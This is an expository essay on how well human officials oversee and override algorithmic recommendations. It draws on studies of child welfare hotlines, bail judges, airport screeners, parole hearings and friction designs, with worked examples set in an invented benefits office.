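The hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 50 are wrong. Suppose two groups of officers, one skilled and one unskilled, each handle the same 1,000 cases and override 50 recommendations.

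| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled officers | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Unskilled officers | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Overrides at random (average) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

Both groups override 5% of recommendations, but the skilled officers cut the office's errors from 50 to 20, while the unskilled officers raise them to 90 despite being twice as good as chance at finding errors. Useful overriding becomes harder as the software improves. When the software is right 95% of the time, officers have to beat chance by a factor of more than ten before their overrides reduce errors. If it were right only 80% of the time, they would have to beat chance by a factor of more than two and a half.

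The threshold moves when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a wrongful refusal, which leaves a family without money, does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Overriding a recommended refusal then helps if more than one in five such overrides is right, because sparing one family outweighs making up to four wrongful payments. Overriding a recommended payment helps only if more than four in five are right. In general:

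share of overrides that must be right = harm of a mistaken override ÷ (harm of a mistaken override + harm of leaving a wrong recommendation in place)

In an earlier example, a hurried officer who thought she had spotted an error was right about 39% of the time. Given the harm assumed here from each kind of mistake, she should act on her suspicion when the software recommends refusal and ignore it when the software recommends payment. The agency would have to decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, because officers who each decided for themselves would treat similar claimants differently.

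### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Researchers usually struggle to tell which recommendations in real cases were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them a chance to find out. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's child welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, or send someone to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

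Database queries sometimes returned zeros for information that was on file, so the tool displayed some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory screen-in labels and 43% of the wrong ones. That is better than chance, but they still screened in 57% of the cases where the label was wrong.

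Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Cases that deserved the mandatory label were investigated about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the range.

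The investigations suggest that the workers chose well. Among investigated families in the same range of displayed scores, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody investigated the families the workers screened out, so the study cannot show how many children in need of help the workers missed.

"Wrong" here also means only that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a particular child, and overriding a correct label isn't always a mistake, since the county may already be working with the family. The half-or-more condition therefore can't establish whether these overrides were good. The study is better evidence that people can protect a system from technical faults than that they can improve on a working model's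 predictions.

The workers may not have noticed anything odd about the scores. They would also have screened in more of the underestimated cases if they had read the records and given the score only moderate weight. This explanation seems more likely, because the tool clearly had some influence. Before its introduction, workers screened in 58% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. This explanation is also encouraging for oversight, because it means an officer who forms her own view of the file can limit the damage from an error she never identifies.

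De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the allegations and open the original records, which contained the missing information. They also wondered whether the workers' experience of deciding without a score had helped. That would be a concern for agencies whose new staff have never worked without one. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which examined the same kind of fault at a child abuse hotline, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for wrong scores.

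### Kentucky's judges and their old habits

American bail decisions also offer evidence, because judges have overridden risk tools in large numbers for years. Under a 2011 Kentucky law, judges had to consider a risk assessment, and defendants it rated low or moderate risk were supposed to go free without cash bail. Judges could always override this default but had to give a reason, as *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* explains.

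In a 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined a law that required judges to consider a risk assessment tool when setting bail. The law raised the release rate only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Comparing decisions before and after the law can show how far the tool changed them, but not whether judges were right to depart from it. They may have ignored good advice or learned where the advice was poor. Missed court dates and new arrests rose along with releases, so the results do not plainly favour following the tool.

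Some overrides look hard to defend. The economist Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

A later study by Albright, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges received explicit recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. The predictions of risk stayed the same, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame if someone released on official advice commits a crime.

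Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Some decisions about whether to override therefore depend on the official's own position and have little to do with the case.

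### Judges compared with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most direct attempt to measure the quality of overrides. It analyses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law requires these judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm recommends detaining the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest scores for new arrests and releasing everyone else. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

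Counting how many of these overrides turned out well would be misleading. Most of the high-risk defendants whom judges released committed no recorded misconduct, so a judge who released high-risk people at random would appear to be right most of the time. A judge may also override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. That is a disagreement about policy and doesn't mean she is better or worse at predicting who will miss court.

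Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 83% of defendants, which was the average, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 83% with the lowest scores:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

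If the result is above zero, the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made the decisions less accurate.

The second rate is hard to find because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. Someone in jail can't miss a court date, so no one knows whether that person would have missed it if free. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

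Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the defendants below a certain score see a misconduct rate of 14%, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending that trend to 100% gives 16%, an estimate of the rate if everyone below that score were released. They repeated this for a range of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate.

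One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These judges are the closest real counterpart to the two groups in the benefits office, because they overrode at much the same rate but their overrides had opposite effects.

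The difference seems to lie in private information, facts that the judge has but the algorithm doesn't use. The report each judge received listed several, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any signs of mental illness. The unskilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other people whom the algorithm rated low risk. In a survey about setting cash bail, the skilled judges put far more weight than the unskilled ones on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and far less on demographic factors such as race.

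These results depend on the extended lines being accurate and on judges pursuing only the aim the law allows. A judge who quietly spared parents of small children might look unskilled because she had another aim. The researchers found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that such aims explain the whole gap. Their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the skilled ones, so a court could not use them to decide whose overrides to trust.

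The 90% figure should not be applied to benefits officers. Bail judges forecast what a person will do, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people tend to do worse than statistical models at forecasting. A benefits officer can use documents to settle whether last month's income was over the limit. The judges also generally decided from the report, without speaking to the defendant, before a hearing of less than five minutes. More time with the defendant might have given them better private information, or it might have given them more details to overreact to.

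### How caseworkers explain a disagreement

Court data record what officials decided but not why. The best source on officials' reasons is the recorded discussions of child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues used these to show that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and blamed the algorithm when they disagreed with it. The transcripts cover 207 referrals in 41 meetings. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, and those with access to the tool were told to look at the score only after discussing the case.

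The teams' treatment of middling scores was partly a design problem. A team has to decide whether to investigate, and one caseworker called a score of 12 out of 20 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who ended up in care, but the teams discussed only the score. The percentage would have been more informative, since the risk was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

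When a score surprised them, some teams had good reasons to discount it. In one case, the team thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight, while the new report concerned a step-parent. In other cases, a social worker was already involved with the family. The tool used 460 pieces of historical data but nothing from the new report, so the caseworkers had important information that was missing from the score.

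Other explanations were guesses. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use those records. Eiermann and colleagues also found no case in which a team criticised a score that supported its decision, even though a flaw such as giving too much weight to old records would affect those scores too. Selten and colleagues found a similar preference among Dutch police officers for advice they agreed with.

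The scores had no detectable association with the teams' decisions (p = 0.72), and Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts that nobody had been able to explain.

Transcripts are good evidence of how people reason, although these teams knew researchers were recording them and had only recently received the tool. The transcripts can't show whether the teams were right, because they don't record what happened to the children afterwards. There is reason to doubt that they were, since Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate in *Better Together?* that most children in California with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

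A randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, suggests that paying attention to high scores can help. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the effect of showing supervisors a risk score for 4,752 child referrals. With the score, supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Because chance determined which supervisors' cases came with a score, this is strong evidence that supervisors did better with the score than without it. It doesn't show whether they were right when they went against the score, or whether the score alone would have done better still.

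Interviews with social workers also suggest that outright deference is uncommon. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), interviewed 13 practitioners at four sites in Britain and the United States. Nine described combining a tool's output with their own judgement, and a smaller number largely ignored the tool. However, five of the 13 worked at two sites where staff were not yet using the tool in their daily work. The findings also rest on people's own accounts, which may not match what they do. Pilots who shut down an engine on a false alarm said afterwards that an alarm alone would not be enough for them to do so.

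Snow's test cases are more informative. In one, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance. But practitioners also learned that a nearly identical case had been closed by mistake the week before, and that the child in it was being abused. Several said they would now treat the boy more cautiously. Seven of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement showed some bias of this kind. Snow accepts that it may be rational to learn from such a case, since it suggests that the tool can miss abuse. But one case is weak evidence, and the unskilled bail judges made a similar adjustment with no detectable gain in accuracy.

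### When an officer knows more than the software

Officers have the strongest reason to override when they know a relevant fact that the software did not have. Allegheny's workers could see records that the tool had read as zeros. In the benefits office, an officer might phone an employer and learn that a claimant's last payslip included a one-off payment for unused holiday. If the rules exclude such payments, she has good reason to override a refusal based on that payslip, even though the software is right 95% of the time.

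A fact can be new to the software and still be useless, like the out-of-state address. If a relevant fact is already part of the calculation, an officer who adjusts for it counts it twice. To avoid this, officers need to know what information the software uses, and the Douglas County teams did not. Officers' advantage will also shrink as tools improve. The Douglas County model could not read the new report, but a current language model can, so officers will increasingly have to find information the software lacks outside the file, such as from a phone call or home visit.

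Finding and checking such facts takes time. In the earlier example, officers who looked quickly at every file found an apparent contradiction in 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and about 47 of the 950 right ones. If they overrode all 77, about 67 errors would remain, compared with 50 if they overrode none. If they fully checked 360 random files and overrode only the errors they confirmed, 32 would remain.

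They could do better by combining the two. Full checks on the 77 suspicious files would take about 1,540 of the office's 7,200 minutes, leaving just over five and a half minutes for a first look at each of the 1,000 files. If that were long enough to find the same contradictions, the officers would correct 30 errors, add none and leave 20. This would match the skilled group's result, even though these officers' first suspicions are wrong more often than not.

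## Fatigue, rare errors and long queues

Skimming all 1,000 files and fully checking the suspicious ones works only if officers notice contradictions as reliably in the fiftieth file of the day as in the first. They may not, and people usually blame fatigue. That word covers at least four effects that need different remedies. A rest break, for example, may revive someone who has watched a screen for too long, but it does not help an officer who overlooks errors because errors are rare.

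| Effect | What brings it on | Where most of the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching for something | Laboratory displays and X-ray images |
| Low-prevalence effect | Having very few targets to find | Laboratory displays and X-ray images |
| Decision fatigue | The number of decisions already made | Parole hearings, loan applications, calls to nurses |
| Workload-driven reliance | Having too much to do at once | Flight simulators |

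No study appears to have followed benefits officers through a day of checking AI recommendations, so all of this evidence comes from other kinds of work.

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their patrols went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in steps and report when it occasionally moved twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

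Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In the second case, false alarms should fall along with correct detections. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two studies from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions, and adds that people may instead stop looking for a while. In casework, an officer who demands stronger evidence would still notice an unusual payslip late in the afternoon but no longer think it worth investigating.

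Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for agencies that rely on reminders. Feedback is hard to provide in casework because officers seldom learn that a recommendation they approved was wrong.

Airport security provides the best evidence from people at work. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time for four months, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The airport's software inserted pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags, so the researchers knew what each screener had missed. Both groups caught about 86% of the fictional weapons.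 In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were working through images quickly, and they then spent less time on each one. An earlier study of airport data by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern, with detection falling from 94% to 87% after half an hour when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute.

Buser and colleagues let screeners stop when they felt tired, and the average session lasted 35 minutes, so the results may understate the effect of a compulsory hour of screening. Differences between individual screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the explained variation in detection as all the other measured factors combined, including time and workload.

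These findings may not transfer well to case files. At 5.4 images a minute, a screener sees 50 images in about nine minutes, whereas an officer in the invented benefits office spends all day on 50 recommendations, and her files are more varied. The National Academies describe experiments with complex displays, some with as many as 36 sources to watch, in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although people still missed many signals. An officer who reads whole files may therefore suffer little from the vigilance decrement, but one who glances at each recommendation for a few seconds is working much more like a screener.

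### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss something if it seldom appears, even when they are fresh. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and others later found this "low-prevalence effect" among newly trained American airport screeners too.

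The likely reason is that when targets are rare, "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before saying yes. An older experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described in *The vigilance decrement*, fits this explanation. Participants looked for rows of disks in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. As the share of such rows rose from 2% to 36%, participants became readier to say yes, so they found more of the rows but also raised more false alarms.

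The effect can outlast the conditions that caused it. In several experiments that the National Academies cite, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, however common signals were in the later test. If the same is true of casework, officers who learned the job with a tool that often made mistakes may be better at catching a more accurate tool's errors than colleagues who have only used the more accurate one.

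All this evidence concerns searching for a visible target. An officer skimming a file for anything that looks wrong is searching in this sense, and she can stop whenever she likes. An officer doing a full check works out the claimant's entitlement herself, so the rarity of errors should affect her arithmetic much less. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a bigger threat to quick looks than to full checks, although an officer who has found nothing for a week may also start to cut her full checks short.

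### The parole judges

The most famous evidence on tired officials comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes a case, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

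The proposed explanation is decision fatigue, the idea that each decision uses up mental energy and makes people more likely to choose the easiest option. For these judges, the easiest option was to refuse the request and leave things as they were. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written rulings were about half as long.

This explanation works only if the cases at the end of a session were as strong as those at the start. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order depended on when prisoners' lawyers arrived, judges chose their breaks without knowing which cases came next, and recorded facts such as the seriousness of the crime did not vary with a case's position.

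*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) explains how critics disputed this. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and learned that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and typically heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners succeed less often, so approvals would fall during a session even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held after they accounted for legal representation, and that the order of cases did not depend on the prison. However, they had data on the prison for only five of the 50 days, and they did not report how much accounting for legal representation reduced the effect.

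Scheduling could also produce the pattern. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who is never tired or hungry, takes cases in random order, and stops for a break if the next case looks too long to finish within the hour. With six minutes left, there is time for a typical refusal but not for a typical approval. The last cases before a break are therefore mostly refusals, and the approval rate drops sharply towards the end of the session. This explanation requires that the judge or the staff can guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Glöckner concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

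Two of the three original researchers later studied new data from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examined 804 rulings and found a smaller fall, from about 60% to about 30%. Lawyers did not seem to explain the fall, and the researchers found little sign that judges were mainly aiming for a set session length. They also report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order of cases at random, which differs from the 2011 account. Case order now seems likely to have some effect in these courts, around half the size first reported, but it is much less certain that tiredness causes it.

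Results from other settings are mixed. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* found that bank credit officers turned down more requests around the middle of the day. An electronic system set the order of their cases, so the officers couldn't have saved the easy ones for later. But a large 2025 study by David Andersson and colleagues found no evidence of decision fatigue among Swedish nurses who assess callers to a medical helpline. The nurses' work is closer to a benefits officer's, since they deal with one member of the public after another and decide what each should get. Meier and colleagues cite research in which asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants, the reverse of the parole pattern.

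Chatziathanasiou warns against using the parole study as an argument for AI in the courts, because doubtful evidence makes human judgment look worse than it is. Using the study to argue for decision support raises another problem. The easiest option for a parole judge was to refuse, but the easiest option for an officer with a recommendation on her screen is to accept it. If decisions do tire her, she will become more likely to accept the software's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

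### The influence of the previous case

Long queues can also distort decisions for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that American asylum judges tended to decide a case the opposite way from the one before it. The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that a run of identical results makes a different one more likely. A judge who has granted two claims in a row may therefore expect the third to be weak.

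Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* reports on 150,357 asylum decisions made by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Judges who were neither very lenient nor very strict were about one percentage point less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous claim. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant the next claim than after two refusals.

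This evidence is stronger than the parole study because courts assigned cases to judges at random and judges took them in the order of filing. The researchers also allowed for changes in how often other judges in the same court were granting asylum, in case strong or weak claims arrived in batches. In a draft of the paper, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) gave a formula for the share of decisions that the effect reverses:

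share reversed = 2 × size of the effect × share granted × share refused

For a judge who grants half of all claims, a one-percentage-point effect reverses 0.5% of decisions (2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5). The draft's highest estimate for asylum judges was 2%. No one can identify the claimants affected, because the data don't show which claims deserved to succeed.

Judges might instead be comparing each claim with the last one, so that an ordinary case looks weak after a very strong one. Chen and colleagues thought this fitted the evidence less well but could not completely rule it out. The effect was larger among less experienced decision makers and when similar cases came close together, as they do in a benefits office. In a related experiment with Indian loan officers, it shrank when they had a financial reason to be accurate or spent longer on the application.

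Nobody seems to have tested whether overrides follow the same pattern. If they do, an officer who has just found a wrong recommendation would expect the next few to be right and check them less carefully. That would be a mistake even if the software's errors were unrelated, because the next recommendation would still have a 5% chance of being wrong. It would be a worse mistake if errors came in clusters. For example, software that has misread the payslips of one person with two jobs is quite likely to misread those of the next person with two jobs.

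### Relying on the tool to keep up

Overworked people save effort where they can, and trusting an automated system is an easy way to do so. An overloaded officer may stop checking even files she has time to check. This can lead to automation bias caused by workload rather than by a belief that computers are always right.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a flight simulator to test how well people notice an automated system's failures. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They noticed only about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they noticed nearly all of the failures, however reliable the system was.

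The participants could therefore find the failures, but they stopped looking when they had other work and the system behaved predictably. An officer with 50 recommendations a day is in a similar position. Buser and colleagues cite later simulator research that also found that people relied more on automation under heavy load. The screeners in their own study saved effort by speeding up when busy.

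There is little direct evidence from casework. Meier and colleagues cite a finding that judges rule less consistently when their workload is high, but those judges had no software to rely on. Poland's overloaded job centre counsellors rarely changed a computed profile, but the paperwork and monitoring may explain that just as well as their workload.

### When the tool improves

A better tool makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. In the benefits office, software that is wrong in 5% of cases gives each officer 2.5 wrong recommendations a day. If a new version is wrong in 0.5% of cases, each officer receives one wrong recommendation every four days, among 199 correct ones.

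This makes checking less productive even if officers stay as alert as before. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that officers see an apparent contradiction at first look in 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, and then fully check those files.

| | 5% of recommendations wrong | 0.5% of recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a day | 50 | 5 |
| Errors that a first look detects | 30 | 3 |
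| False alarms | About 47 | About 50 |
| Chance that an apparent contradiction is a real error | 39% | 6% |
| Minutes of full checks per error corrected | About 50 | About 350 |

With the new version, an officer who suspects an error is right only about one time in 18, and each error the office corrects takes almost a full officer-day of follow-up checks. She suspects an error two or three times a day but is right only about once every seven working days. She will probably learn that her suspicions are nearly always unfounded and stop following them up. That is a sensible response to experience, and the low-prevalence effect would reinforce it.

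Claimants as a whole may still be better off. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, four errors a day would get through, compared with 20 before. Even if officers caught nothing, only five would get through. With the old version, officers would have had to catch 90% of errors to do as well. An agency should not keep a worse tool merely because it gives officers more practice.

The improvement has two drawbacks, however. A claimant who receives a wrong recommendation now has a 20% chance that an officer will correct it, down from 60%, and it doesn't help her that such errors have become rare. The office also becomes more vulnerable if the software gets worse again. Allegheny County's risk scores went wrong because database queries returned zeros for information that was on file, and a similar fault could appear in any tool after an update. If the error rate returned to 5% while officers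 were still catching only 20% of errors, 40 wrong decisions a day would go out, twice as many as before the tool improved. This would continue until officers went back to checking as carefully as before or someone else noticed the fault. Planted cases, which are test files with known answers, could reveal the fall in the catch rate before such a fault occurred.

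## Friction: making officers think before they accept

When software is nearly always right, officers soon learn that they can approve its recommendations without checking them. Friction is a step that the agency deliberately adds to make this harder. For example, the software might withhold its recommendation until the officer has opened the claimant's payslips. Many of these steps are cognitive forcing functions, which *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) defines as interventions at the moment of decision that disrupt quick, habitual reasoning so that the person analyses the case. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and making a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis as examples.

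### Six forms and their cost

The invented benefits office has 7,200 officer-minutes a day for 1,000 recommendations, and every added step uses some of that time. The times below are also invented. A full check takes 20 minutes, as before.

| Added step | Failure it addresses | Minutes per case | Minutes for all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Anchoring on the software's answer | 20 | 20,000 |
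| A delay before the advice appears | Approving by reflex | 0.5 | 500 |
| Advice only on request | Taking advice before forming any view | 0.1 | 100 |
| Compulsory inspection of named evidence | Not looking at the file | 2 | 2,000 |
| A written reason | Agreeing without grounds | 1 | 1,000 |
| A second officer | One person's mistake or prejudice | 20 | 20,000 |

An officer can decide the claim herself and enter her answer before she sees the recommendation, and may then change her mind. This takes as long as deciding without software, so the office could do it for at most 360 cases a day. A quicker version, at two minutes a case, would ask her to enter only the claimant's monthly income before the recommendation appears. This would keep the recommendation from influencing how she reads the income, but not the rest of her reasoning.

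Delaying the AI's recommendation wastes almost no time if the officer reads the file while she waits, but she could just as easily answer an email. Showing the recommendation only on request takes even less time, though an officer with 50 cases a day will probably request it for every one.

Compulsory inspection is useful when officers never look at the evidence, which Skitka's experiments suggest is the main cause of errors of commission. The software might require the officer to type in the total from the latest payslip before signing, since opening the document is little proof that she has read it. But someone has to choose the documents in advance, so the step doesn't help with evidence that nobody thought of. It also depends on how well the officer reads the documents. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a related workflow, in which people judged an AI's intermediate steps,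 and concluded that precise judgements at those steps were critical to its success.

Asking for a written reason can help because an officer who has none may notice and go back to the file. A second officer helps only if the two decide separately, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions in an online experiment. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the same suggestion and explanation. A comparison group had no AI.

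When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants without friction followed it 64% of the time, while those with friction did so 48% of the time. Friction also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so friction undid only part of the harm that bad advice caused.

Friction did not make people more accurate overall. Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction, 56% with the AI but no friction, and 42% with no AI. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the improvement on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five percentage points. Participants seem to have lost most of that gain by doing slightly worse when the AI was right, although this could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between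 the three kinds of friction.

Participants rated the designs with friction as more complex. Those who most liked and trusted the design they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred might therefore pick the one that led them to accept the most AI errors.

Friction also helped some people more than others. Among participants who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, friction raised the share of fully correct answers after wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The difference in benefit was smaller for identifying the right ingredient, where both groups improved clearly. In a benefits office, an uneven effect would make claimants' protection depend partly on which officer they were assigned.

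### Professionals who decide first

Studies disagree about whether it helps people to decide before seeing an AI's advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 study by Green and Chen in which deciding first improved people's decisions with an AI. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and found it less useful. This limits the benefit, because an officer who becomes more sceptical of all advice will also override more correct recommendations.

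Making an assessment before seeing the AI's advice doesn't stop that advice from influencing the final answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment still moved towards the AI's, whether this made their answer better or worse. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

The most discouraging result comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer at the start, and half decided before seeing it. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they made it correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten,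 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and deciding first did not prevent this. In the last ten recordings, participants who decided first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. There were only two possible answers, so those who decided first accepted nearly half of the wrong recommendations. Yet their first answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. Only one in eight reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable.

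The study was small, and a real tool would seldom fail so completely. A benefits officer may also be more likely to keep her answer, because a payslip and a rule leave less room for doubt than a faint murmur. But the result undermines the assumption that someone who reaches the right answer alone will keep it. An office that uses this procedure should save the officer's first answer. It could then send the file to a colleague whenever the officer switched to the software's answer without citing a document.

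Other kinds of friction have failed with difficult judgements too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Software can instead compare the person's answer with the AI's. In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and an AI assess each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. For an officer, a list of the points of disagreement would be more useful than a bare "refuse", though she would still have to assess the case herself first.

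### Explanations that an officer can check

In the meal experiment, participants who immediately saw the AI's explanations still followed most of its wrong advice. This gives little support to the common hope among agencies that explanations will let officers spot bad recommendations. However, every version of the AI came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations made people rely on it more or less.

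*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) helps to reconcile the mixed findings. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance in the paper's five studies (731 participants) only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. Suppose the benefits software recommends a refusal because "monthly income of £1,900 exceeds the limit; see payslip, page 4". The officer can check that figure in a minute. If the explanation is only that income was the most important factor, she has to do the whole calculation herself, and the explanation may only make the recommendation look more thorough.

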